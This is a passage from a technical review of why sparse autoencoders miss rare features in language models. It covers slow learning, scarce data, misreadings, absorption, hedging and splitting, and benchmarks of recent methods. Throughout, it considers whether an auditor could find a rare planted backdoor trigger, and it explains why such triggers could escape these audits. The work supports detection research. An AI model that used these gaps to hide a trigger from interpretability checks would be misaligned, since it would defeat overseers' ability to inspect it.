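If the frequencies of 16,384 features follow Zipf's law with exponent 1 ($\rho_i = c/i$), the most common feature is 16,384 times as frequent as the rarest. Under ordinary gradient descent, the slowest direction then takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest. For $K$ features and exponent $\alpha$, this lower bound is $K^{\alpha}$.

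Most SAE training uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. For a latent with frequency $\rho$, that typical size is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$, so dividing by it makes the latent's learning speed proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$ instead of $\rho$. Rare latents still learn more slowly than common ones, but the gap is smaller. Vafaii and colleagues derive a condition number, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest, of at least $K^{\alpha/2}$, which is 128 here. This is also the ratio of the slowest learning time to the fastest. They assume that the correct latent values are known and that Adam's estimates have settled. If their analysis held for a trigger that appears once per billion tokens, the trigger would take about 3,000 times as long to learn as a feature found on 1% of tokens, compared with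 10 million times under ordinary gradient descent.

These results apply to a latent that already responds to the right tokens. They do not explain how a latent comes to specialise in a very rare feature. Rescaling also cannot help on batches that don't contain the feature. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears in about one of every 24,000 batches of 4,096 tokens.

### Too little data

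A dictionary is usually trained on far less text than the network it describes. Vafaii and colleagues report that the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and they trained their own dictionaries for a Gemma model on 50 million. Language models are commonly trained on trillions. The table compares these token counts with that of an illustrative model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

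| Training run | Tokens | Expected appearances at 1 in 100 million | Expected appearances at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (illustrative) | 2 trillion | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Gemma Scope, 1 million latents | 16 billion | 160 | 16 |
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 to 524,000 latents | 8 billion | 80 | 8 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 4 billion | 40 | 4 |
| Vafaii and colleagues' dictionaries | 50 million | 0.5 | 0.05 |

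Whether 80 examples are enough depends on how much else is in the activation. As an illustration, take a feature of strength 4 in activations of length 28, and suppose that someone has picked out all the activations that contain it. Averaging $n$ of them leaves the feature at strength 4. The rest shrinks to a length of about $28/\sqrt{n}$, if it varies independently around zero. The match between the average and the feature's true direction is then

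$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{16 + 784/n}},$$

which is 0.37 for 8 examples, 0.79 for 80 and 0.999 for 20,000. An SAE has one advantage over this procedure, because it can subtract the features that it has already learned and so reduce the noise. But nobody tells it which tokens contain the feature.

Training on the same text repeatedly gives a slow latent more time to learn, but the 80 examples remain the only evidence about the feature's direction. If the text contains no examples of the feature, as can happen with a planted trigger, neither a wider dictionary nor a better optimizer will find it.

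### Misread features

A dictionary can have the right decoder column for a feature and still fail to detect it. In most SAEs, each latent's value depends on one fixed weighted sum of the activation. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. Only rain also wets the roof. They give each cause a prior probability of 10% and keep the lawn's wetness the same. If the roof is halfway between wet and dry, the probability that the sprinkler was on is 29%. If the roof is clearly wet, rain explains the wet lawn and the sprinkler's probability drops to 3%. The best encoder with one weighted sum per cause gives 14% and 6% instead.

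Their Proposition 4.1 makes this general. Let $x = \Phi z + \epsilon$, where the features $z_j$ are independent and either on or off, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Suppose that feature $i$'s column is neither perpendicular nor parallel to at least one other column. Then there are no weights $w$, offset $b$ and function $f$ such that

$$f(w^{\top}x + b) = P(z_i = 1 \mid x) \quad\text{for every } x.$$

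In the two-feature case of the proof, evidence for the first feature increases fastest along $\phi_1 + g(x)\,\phi_2$, where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the columns and $g(x)$ changes with the evidence for the second feature. This direction changes with $x$, but a weighted sum with fixed weights $w$ responds only to changes along $w$. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs when they use a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, because whether one of their latents fires depends on the values of all the others.

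The proposition rules out a perfect reading, but a single weighted sum may still come close when overlaps are small. The proposition holds at any frequency, though misreadings are a bigger problem for rare features. Suppose a common feature is active on 1% of tokens and activates a rare feature's latent on 1% of those, producing 100 false readings per million tokens. If the rare feature appears once per million tokens, the latent's precision is about 1% and its F1 about 0.02, even if it activates every time the feature appears.

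Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse what happens when overlapping features are active together. They assume that the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. For arrows in opposite pairs or regular polygons, they show that one optimal SAE uses the network's own arrows. In one example, three arrows are 120 degrees apart and the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each latent's input is its own feature's strength minus half of the other two, which gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and the ReLU sets the last to zero. The SAE therefore represents the first feature at less than half its strength and misses the other two.

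No encoder could have determined that the third feature was present. Equal strengths along the three arrows cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation. A better encoder might still have found the second feature.

Rarity does not cause shrinking or vanishing. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact as features become so sparse that two are almost never active at once. This requires all the features to be sparse. A rare feature in a language model normally appears alongside many common ones, so its own rarity does not prevent it from shrinking or vanishing. The proof also assumes that every feature is equally frequent, and its assumptions about width and training exclude the effects of scarce latents, slow learning and scarce data.

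### Tests with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a large set of artificial activations for testing SAEs. The set has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Their base frequencies range from 40% to 0.05%. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent are never active together. The benchmark also adds random correlations between features.

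Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than there are true features. Of the five designs they tried at that width, Matryoshka SAEs recovered and detected features best, but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next. They lowered the reconstruction error by exploiting overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has learned them.

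Vafaii and colleagues used the same benchmark with 16,384 latents, one for each feature. They trained most designs on 200 million activations, in which even the rarest features appear roughly 100,000 times. Latents and data are both plentiful, so the remaining obstacles are slow learning and misreading. Their Rare F1 is the average F1 over the least frequent quarter of the features.

| Method | F1, all features | Rare F1 | Dead latents | Rare F1 with measures against dead latents |
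|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 | 0.729 |
| BatchTopK | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 | 0.846 |
| ReLU with $L_1$ penalty | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 | – |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 | – |
| Matching pursuit | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 | – |
| BeFOND | 0.970 | 0.952 | under 1 | – |

The figures are averages over three runs, except those in the last column, which come from one run each. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs missed many of the rare features, even though neither the width nor the data prevented them from learning those features. About half of the JumpReLU SAE's latents were dead.

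For the last column, Vafaii and colleagues trained these three designs differently. In the BatchTopK SAE, they reserved a place in each batch for every latent's strongest activation, so that weaker latents would still get some training. In the other two, they periodically reset dead latents, as Bricken and colleagues had done. The scores rose steeply, which suggests that many features had been missing because latents had died. But they also changed the learning-rate schedule and the target number of active latents, so the resets may not explain the whole increase.

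Matching pursuit and the modified Matryoshka SAE scored higher on the rarest quarter of features than on features overall, so rarity alone does not make a feature hard to find at these frequencies.

BeFOND, Vafaii and colleagues' own method, has no encoder. For each activation, it repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is active. A latent that is likely to be active lowers the probability of others with overlapping directions, because it already accounts for part of the activation they would explain. BeFOND then updates the dictionary with the natural gradient.

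The mean-field method in the table also refines its readings step by step but learns its dictionary with Adam. Its lower Rare F1 is consistent with slow learning, although the two methods differ in other ways too. In a closer comparison that varied the type of gradient, the version with natural gradients for both reading and learning reached a Rare F1 of 0.280 after 1,000 updates, more than either version with ordinary-gradient learning reached after 100,000. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so this comparison is not perfectly controlled either.

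The benchmark probably suits BeFOND, whose latents are either on or off. The artificial features are nearly so, with average strengths between 4 and 5 and usually little variation. Vafaii and colleagues also switched off an option that makes a specific feature's strength depend on its parent's.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied the frequencies directly. They generated 768-dimensional activations from sets of 3,072 to 12,288 features, with Zipf exponents of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The four exponents and four dictionary sizes gave 16 combinations. An exponent of 0 makes all features equally common, and higher exponents give a longer tail of rare ones. Six existing SAE designs recovered features well when the features were few and similarly frequent. Recovery fell sharply as the number of features and the exponent rose.

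Rarity is not the only reason dictionaries miss features. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE's average match with the true directions fell from 0.98 to 0.18 as the number of features rose from about 3,000 to about 12,000, and a ReLU SAE's fell from 0.98 to 0.37. But an average of 60 features were active regardless of the total, so each feature also became four times rarer, and these runs don't fully separate the effect of frequency from that of crowding.

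Choi and colleagues also tested how much of the failure comes from encoder errors. They kept the trained dictionaries and replaced the encoder's output with latent values optimized separately for each activation. For the ReLU SAE with about 3,000 features, the average correlation between latent values and true values rose from 0.83 to 0.98. But for TopK with about 9,000 features, where the dictionary had mostly failed to learn the right directions, the correlation stayed at 0.05. A better encoder therefore helps only with features the dictionary already contains.

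The paper's own method, ConSDL, optimizes the latent values for each activation throughout training. It also penalizes pairs of columns that are very similar and active together, which discourages duplicates. It recovered the features nearly perfectly in all 16 settings. In the hardest setting, the rarest feature appears in roughly 500 of the million training examples, assuming the average number of active features stays at 60. The other designs did much worse with the same examples, so a lack of data cannot explain their failures.

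Artificial data leaves out several things that matter for a rare trigger. Every feature is a single direction by construction, and the features in SynthSAEBench have similar strengths, so learning a frequent one almost always helps the dictionary more than learning a rare one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, meaning that a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that passes may still fail there. Most importantly, the rare features are not very rare. A feature active on 0.05% of activations is 500,000 times as common as a trigger that appears once per billion tokens.

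### Remedies on language models

Researchers have no list of a real model's true features, so they cannot calculate Rare F1 for it. Vafaii and colleagues instead tested BeFOND on Gemma 2 2B with two indirect measures. In the first, they tried to detect each of 113 labelled properties of text from a single latent. With 524,000 latents, BeFOND's average accuracy was 78.9%, against 77.4% for the Gemma Scope SAE of the same width. In the second, they changed one attribute of an entity inside the model and checked whether its other attributes stayed the same. BeFOND scored 0.83 and Gemma Scope 0.76.

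BeFOND achieved this with 50 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope, although its training took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK's on the same text. Its data efficiency is encouraging for features with few examples. But 50 million tokens would probably not contain a feature that appears once in 100 million, so these results cannot show that BeFOND recovers features that rare.

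Choi and colleagues trained ConSDL on two image models and two language models from different random starts, then compared the dictionaries. Agreement between the dictionaries was 17.6% higher than the average for six SAE designs, and agreement between latent values was 35.9% higher. In their artificial tests, agreement between runs correlated closely with recovery of the true features. But two dictionaries can also agree because they omit the same rare features, so on a real model agreement is only indirect evidence that the true features were recovered.

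Muhamed and colleagues instead made the rare features more common in the training text. To train a specialised SAE, they started with a general SAE and a small sample of text from the domain of interest. They used a search system to find similar passages in a large general collection, then continued training the SAE on those passages alone. A feature that is rare in general text can be fairly common in these passages, which makes it more useful to include in the dictionary. The SAE also has more examples of the feature and learns it faster.

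In their physics experiment, they started with 9,200 tokens of research papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of web text. They used these to train a 16,384-latent SAE for the first Gemma 2B model. When they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted physics text better than with an SAE that had continued training on general text. They also looked at which words each latent makes the model more likely to produce, and found that the specialised SAE's latents covered a larger share of the rare words in physics papers. This measure is indirect, since a latent that promotes a rare word may not detect the corresponding concept in the input.

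Their largest reported gain was with a classifier that predicts whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had learned to rely on gender. When Muhamed and colleagues removed the latents that carried gender information, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. After they retrained the classifier, the difference almost disappeared, at 89.0% against 89.5%. Gender is also a common concept, so although the experiment shows that specialised SAEs give finer control within a domain, it provides little evidence about very rare features.

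They also tried changing the loss itself. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, to which rare features contribute little. Their tilted loss gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the SAE's loss on example $i$ of a batch of $N$. The tilted loss is close to the average loss when $t$ is near zero, and approaches the largest loss in the batch as $t$ grows. In an SAE with 64 latents for a very small story-writing model, it reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. When Muhamed and colleagues combined it with retrieval in the physics experiment, the latents covered more rare words, and explanations of the latents better predicted their activity on new text.

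Specialised SAEs depend on the initial sample, as Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge, and can miss relevant concepts if that sample is unrepresentative. A representative sample is easy to find for physics or toxic language, but an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no sample to start from, because nobody knows which domain the trigger belongs to. The tilted loss does not need an initial sample, but it can give more weight to a trigger only if the trigger appears in the SAE's training text.

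## Merged and split features

Merging and splitting can hide a rare feature even when a latent fires on its tokens. In an invented example, feature A is active on every date in a text and feature B only on 14 March 1897, so B never occurs without A. B could detect a planted trigger. The features' directions, $a$ and $b$, are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when active. The date 14 March 1897 therefore adds $a + b$ to the activation, and any other date adds $a$.

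A correct dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both latents fire on the special date. The table compares this with four kinds of incorrect dictionary.

| Outcome | Latents in the dictionary | What happens on the special date |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | One for dates, one for the special date | Both fire, along $a$ and $b$ |
| Absorption | One for dates with a gap, one for the special date | Only the specific latent fires, along $a + b$ |
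| Hedging | One for dates, tilted slightly towards $b$ | The date latent fires and most of $b$ is missing |
| Composition | One for a frequent combination of features | The combined latent fires, along $a + b$ |
| Splitting | One for each month, none for dates in general | The March latent fires, and $b$ may be missing |

Absorption and composition overlap in this example. B always comes with A, so a latent that absorbs A's direction represents their combination. Absorption also leaves a gap in the general latent. Composition can also merge features that often appear apart, as when a dictionary has one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

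### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

On the special date, two correct latents each have the value 1, so the $L_1$ penalty is 2 (times $\lambda$). A single latent with the column $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one, reproduces the activation with the value $\sqrt{2}$:

$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} = a + b, \qquad \text{penalty } \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41 \text{ instead of } 2.$$

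The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the combined latent is better only because its penalty is lower. The dictionary still needs a latent along $a$ for ordinary dates, but that latent must be inactive on the special date. If its encoder direction is $a - b$, its activation is 1 on an ordinary date and 0 on the special one.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the loss also falls at every step along the way. They let the general latent read along $a - \delta b$ and give the specific latent the column $b + \delta a$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while the average penalty is

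$$p_{A\text{ only}} + (2-\delta)\,p_{A\text{ and }B}.$$

The column for the specific latent gets longer as $\delta$ grows, so the penalty on the special date falls from 2 to 1. With columns held at length one, the penalty falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. It never rises along the way in either case, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross.

Among features B that are common enough to have their own latent, greater rarity does not make the correct solution more attractive relative to the absorbing one. The saving from absorption is proportional to B's frequency, but so is the benefit of giving B a latent.

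Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all of them perfectly. When a specific feature, active on 5% of inputs, appeared only together with a general feature active on 25%, the general feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both. Absorption was partial when the general feature varied in strength. Its latent then fired at about 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and not at all when the general feature was at 0.75. Absorption was also partial when the specific feature appeared alone 5% of the time. The general feature's latent then still fired on shared inputs, but at 0.67.

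### Absorption in the first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. They needed a general feature with known exceptions, so they chose spelling. They prompted the model for the first letter of a word and took its activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples, and then looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe.

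One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on a series of S-words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and a probe classified it correctly. A latent that fired only on variants of "short" fired instead. Its column had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its value was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

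Chanin and colleagues showed that this contribution affected the model's output. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent's column, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Their absorption rate is the share of tokens correctly classified by the probe on which no latent for the letter fires and a single other latent, slightly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate rose as dictionaries became wider and as fewer latents were active per token. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open SAEs and ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure is conservative because it excludes cases in which the general latent fires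 weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the letter's identity to another token.

Absorption mainly damages the description of the general latent. That latent's strongest examples all fit "starts with S", so a reader can't tell from them that "short" is missing. A rare feature that absorbs a general one still has its own latent, which fires on the right tokens but has a misleading direction. In the date example, the absorbing column has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $b$, the same as with $a$.

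### Hedging when there is only one latent

A very rare feature usually has no latent of its own, for the reasons that cause omission. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for dates, which fires with the value 1 on every date, and that a share $r$ of dates are the special one. The column $d$ that minimizes the squared error is then the average of what the latent has to reproduce:

$$d = (1-r)\,a + r\,(a+b) = a + r\,b.$$

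With $d = a$, the reconstruction misses $b$ on a share $r$ of dates, so the average squared error per date is $r$. Tilting the column lowers the error to $r(1-r)$. If the special date makes up a fifth of all dates, the column tilts by 11 degrees.

At $r$ = 1 in 10,000, the tilt is less than 0.006 degrees, and the overlap with $b$ is 0.0001. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap more than 150 times as much, so nobody inspecting the column could tell that it contains a trace of B. The latent also looks fully explained, because the description "fires on dates" is correct on every token, including the special date. B shows up only as a reconstruction error of length almost 1, on one date in 10,000.

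In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the second feature appeared in 20% of the cases where the first did, and never without it, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first, slightly more than the formula's 0.2. The formula fixes the latent's value at 1, but a real latent can take a larger value when both features are present. Allowing this raises the best ratio to 0.24 for one latent without an offset or a penalty.

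Hedging does not require that B always come with A. If B also appears on a share $s$ of the inputs without A, the SAE's learned offset can take on $s\,b$, and the best column becomes

$$d = a + (r - s)\,b.$$

This fits what Chanin and colleagues found in their other tests. With independent features ($r = s = 0.2$), the latent learned the first feature correctly and the offset contained 0.2 of the second. When the second feature was more likely to occur if the first was absent, the latent contained a negative amount of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the tilt only when the features were positively correlated and neither implied the other.

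Making the dictionary narrower therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and requires each feature to have its own latent, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction error and happens when one feature has no latent. Hedging also shifts a latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, while absorption adds a negative component of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder without changing its decoder.

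Chanin and colleagues used this difference to measure hedging in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to a copy, and trained both versions on another 250 million. If the old latents had been hedging, their columns should lose the part that the new latents represent. The shift was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer and shrank with width, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tried. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to fire on stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest part of the new direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets.

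The baseline for chance was the shift along random directions. Old and new latents both point in directions that are common in real activations, so some of the shift could be incidental. The measure also averages over all old latents, so it would not detect a tilt of 0.0001 in one of them.

### Wrongly chosen sparsity

An SAE can mix features even when it has a latent for each one, if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five perpendicular features, of which two were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents learned the features perfectly. When the researchers started another SAE from the correct dictionary but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average, training moved it away from that dictionary. Four of the latents picked up a part of the fifth feature, positive or negative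 depending on how that feature was correlated with their own.

This happens because a mixed latent can partly represent a feature when the limit on active latents keeps that feature's own latent from firing. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when the limit is below the true number of active features. The common practice of comparing SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary.

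Setting the limit too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct. Setting it too low affected every latent, especially those for the most frequent features. Raising the limit later in training did not fully repair the damage.

Nobody knows the right number of active latents per token for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it indirectly in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using dictionaries of 32,768 latents. They measured how much the dictionary columns overlap, which should increase with mixing, and how well a few latents detect labelled concepts. Both measures pointed to about 200, whereas many open SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents per token. They conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

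That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the result on artificial data. The overlap curve for one of the Gemma layers was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using such curves mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. In the earlier first-letter tests, latents were cleanest at 25 to 100 active latents per token, depending on the layer. There may be no single right value, since at 750 active latents Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the limit was too high for some latents and too low for others.

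Mixing affects common and rare features differently. If the amount of mixing depends on how often features occur together, as it does in the hedging formula, the date latent contains hardly any of B, because B occurs with only one date in 10,000. Any latent for B can contain a lot of A, because A is present whenever B is. The common latent therefore looks clean even though a rare feature is mixed into it, while the rare latent looks like a version of the common one.

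### A test that found neither recovery nor merging

These experiments use few features or little superposition. MAIS, a 2026 research agenda by Lionel Levine, specified a more demanding experiment to map when an SAE recovers true features and when it merges them. Plascencia (2026) carried out part of it in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The data contain 256 features in 64 dimensions, most of them active on 1 in 32 inputs. In some pairs, a child feature appears only with its parent, on 1 in 1,024 inputs. The plan varies the share of such pairs, the $L_1$ penalty and the number of latents, giving 165 combinations with 20 random starts each.

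Plascencia ran 10 of the 165 combinations, training 200 SAEs, and found no recoveries and no merges. Recovery meant that each of the 256 features had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merge meant that some latent was almost exactly a combination of two features but did not closely match either one.

The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but with latents that resembled no particular feature, an outcome Plascencia calls diffuse. The typical feature's best match was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the combination. With no parent–child pairs, each input activated an average of 8 features but about 123 latents, nearly twice the number of dimensions. Across all 200 SAEs, only 0.42% of the features had a matching latent.

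This seems to contradict the penalty calculation. Levine's agenda proves that the best dictionary has one latent along the parent and one along the combined direction, as in the date example. But the proof assumes only two features and an optimal code for every input. Plascencia's SAEs had 256 features and used an ordinary encoder, so they could fail to reach such a solution even if the proof is correct.

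For each combination, finding no recoveries in 20 runs rules out only recovery rates above roughly 14%, at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 14%, 20 runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. Pooling all 200 runs lowers the limit to 1.5%, but this assumes that all ten combinations have the same chance of recovery. Every run also used the same 256 directions, and the 20 runs within a combination shared their training data, so repeating them with new random starts mainly tests the effect of the start.

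A version of the experiment that used less compute makes it less likely that the ten combinations were unusual. Plascencia trained 3,300 further SAEs, covering all 165 combinations, with small random batches instead of the full data set at each step. Again there were no recoveries and no merges, although a third of these SAEs had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features. In the best combination, an average of 4.6% of features had a matching latent. Plascencia also tried training twice as long for one combination, which did not help.

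The absence of merges is weaker evidence than the absence of recoveries. The definition of a merge excludes both latents that mix ten features and hedged latents. A child appears with its parent 1 time in 32, so the hedging formula gives the column $a + b/32$. Its cosine similarity with the parent is above 0.999, so the test would count it as a match for the parent. The study shows that a plain SAE can fail in another way before absorption becomes an issue, but it can't show that rare features don't get merged. Increasing the share of parent–child pairs also makes more features rare, so the small effect of that share doesn't separate the effect of pairing from the effect of rarity.

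### Splitting, composition and rarely firing latents

Merging hides a rare feature inside a common latent. Splitting and composition do the reverse and create rare latents from common features.

Bricken and colleagues first described splitting in 2023, when they noticed that wider dictionaries often replaced a latent with several more specific ones. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary may end up with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the general category is what the network uses. In the first-letter task, one Gemma Scope SAE had two latents for L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find and together cover the feature.

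Feature splitting can mislead anyone who takes a latent's firing frequency for a feature's. Suppose that dates make up 1% of tokens and a very wide dictionary has one latent for each of the 366 days of the year. Each latent then fires on about one token in 37,000 on average, which is rare enough to count as dead under the 0.01% cut-off that Barez and colleagues mention. But the network may have no separate feature for each day, and could instead represent a day through its month and its number, both of which are common.

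Composition has the same effect. If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, a latent for their combination fires on 0.01% of tokens. Each time it replaces the two separate latents, it lowers the penalty by the same 0.59, so training favors including it when the dictionary has latents to spare.

Researchers have looked for such combinations by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder columns of the first. Chanin and colleagues cite a case in which this method split a latent for Einstein into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Martin-Linares and Ling summarize related work by Leask and colleagues (2025), which found that many latents are approximately mixtures of a few more basic directions. This makes it doubtful that latents are the smallest units of a network's representation. It doesn't prove that the network has no Einstein feature, since a direction for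 Einstein could lie close to those for Germans and physicists and still have its own function.

### Disagreement between dictionaries

Changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, changes which latents it learns. If latents matched the network's features, dictionaries trained on the same network should contain the same latents. A latent found with one seed but not another could be a real feature that the second dictionary missed or a product of the first training run.

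Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that dictionaries vary but argue that a stable set of features underlies them. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set, and that the features' directions differ enough for the features to be recoverable. Under further conditions on the data, they prove that larger SAEs recover more of this set, starting with the most prevalent features, provided that each SAE has the right sparsity and a loss close enough to the minimum.

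A test of the theory used two models that turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Among dictionaries trained on five different collections of text, each pair shared between 26% and 59% of its latents. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, most pairs shared nothing and the highest overlap was 15%.

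Peng and colleagues also predict that splitting can reverse, because a large enough dictionary has room for both a general feature and its specific versions. In three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), both general and specific features were easiest to recover at one of the two largest dictionary sizes. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. This conflicts with the idea that larger dictionaries only make latents more specific, but not with the absorption results, which come from smaller SAEs and single-token activations.

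The dictionaries agree mostly on common features, so a trigger feature could still be missing from all of them. The matches also don't rule out hedging, because a tilt of 0.0001 would not stop two latents from matching.

Agreement between seeds does not guarantee that a feature is real either. An informal replication of Bricken and colleagues' work on a one-layer language model found that about 60% of the SAE's latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These latents formed a cluster well apart from the others in firing frequency. Their encoder directions were also almost the same, with 97.5% of them having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. On one input, 95% of them fired together. If each had represented a different rare feature, they should have fired on different inputs.

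A second SAE, trained with a different seed, produced a cluster with nearly the same encoder direction (the two clusters' averages had a cosine similarity of 0.96). This direction therefore passes the agreement test for being a feature of the network, but attempts to interpret it mostly failed. The latents' decoder columns also pointed in many directions, and removing the whole cluster barely affected how well the SAE's output could replace the original activations. When training forced the latents away from the shared direction, a new cluster formed along another one.

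The cause of the cluster remains unclear. One suggestion is that its latents were useless and on their way to becoming dead, but this does not fit well with the rise in their firing frequency late in training. The size of the cluster depends on the training method and the model. Bricken and colleagues' own comparable dictionary had about 7% of its latents in such a cluster, and a two-layer model trained with the same settings as the replication had few such latents.

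A latent that rarely fires does not necessarily represent a rare feature of the network. It may cover only some cases of a common feature, combine several common features, or be a by-product of training. The number of rare latents therefore does not measure how many rare features a dictionary has found. To establish that a latent represents a rare feature, researchers have to check the inputs on which it fires and test whether changing it affects the network's behaviour.

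### Nested and tree-structured dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. In the date example, suppose the date latent is in the first part and the latent for 14 March 1897 is not. If the date latent did not activate on that date, the first part's reconstruction would lack $a$, and its error would rise. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had substantially less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, and their reconstruction was competitive. They also detected rare features better than BatchTopK SAEs did on SynthSAEBench.

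The first part of the dictionary is a narrow SAE, however, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues showed this with one general feature and three specific ones. A plain SAE showed absorption, while an SAE whose general latent had to reconstruct the input entirely on its own showed hedging. When they gave the inner reconstruction a quarter of the weight of the full one, the two errors nearly cancelled and the dictionary was almost correct. For Gemma 2 2B, they nested five dictionaries and gave each one about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This SAE did better than plain and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs at detecting concepts with a few latents, changing one concept without disturbing others, and avoiding splitting. Higher weights did better on one related test, and the researchers could not explain why.

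When B is very rare, replacing absorption with hedging improves the representation of A. Absorption would stop the date latent from firing on the special date, whereas hedging tilts it by 0.0001. But the change doesn't improve the representation of B unless the outer part of the dictionary has a latent for it.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific latent can fire only when its parent latent fires, so it cannot replace the parent on any input. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs match or exceed the best existing designs on absorption, splitting and composition, and find many more meaningful pairs of general and specific latents.

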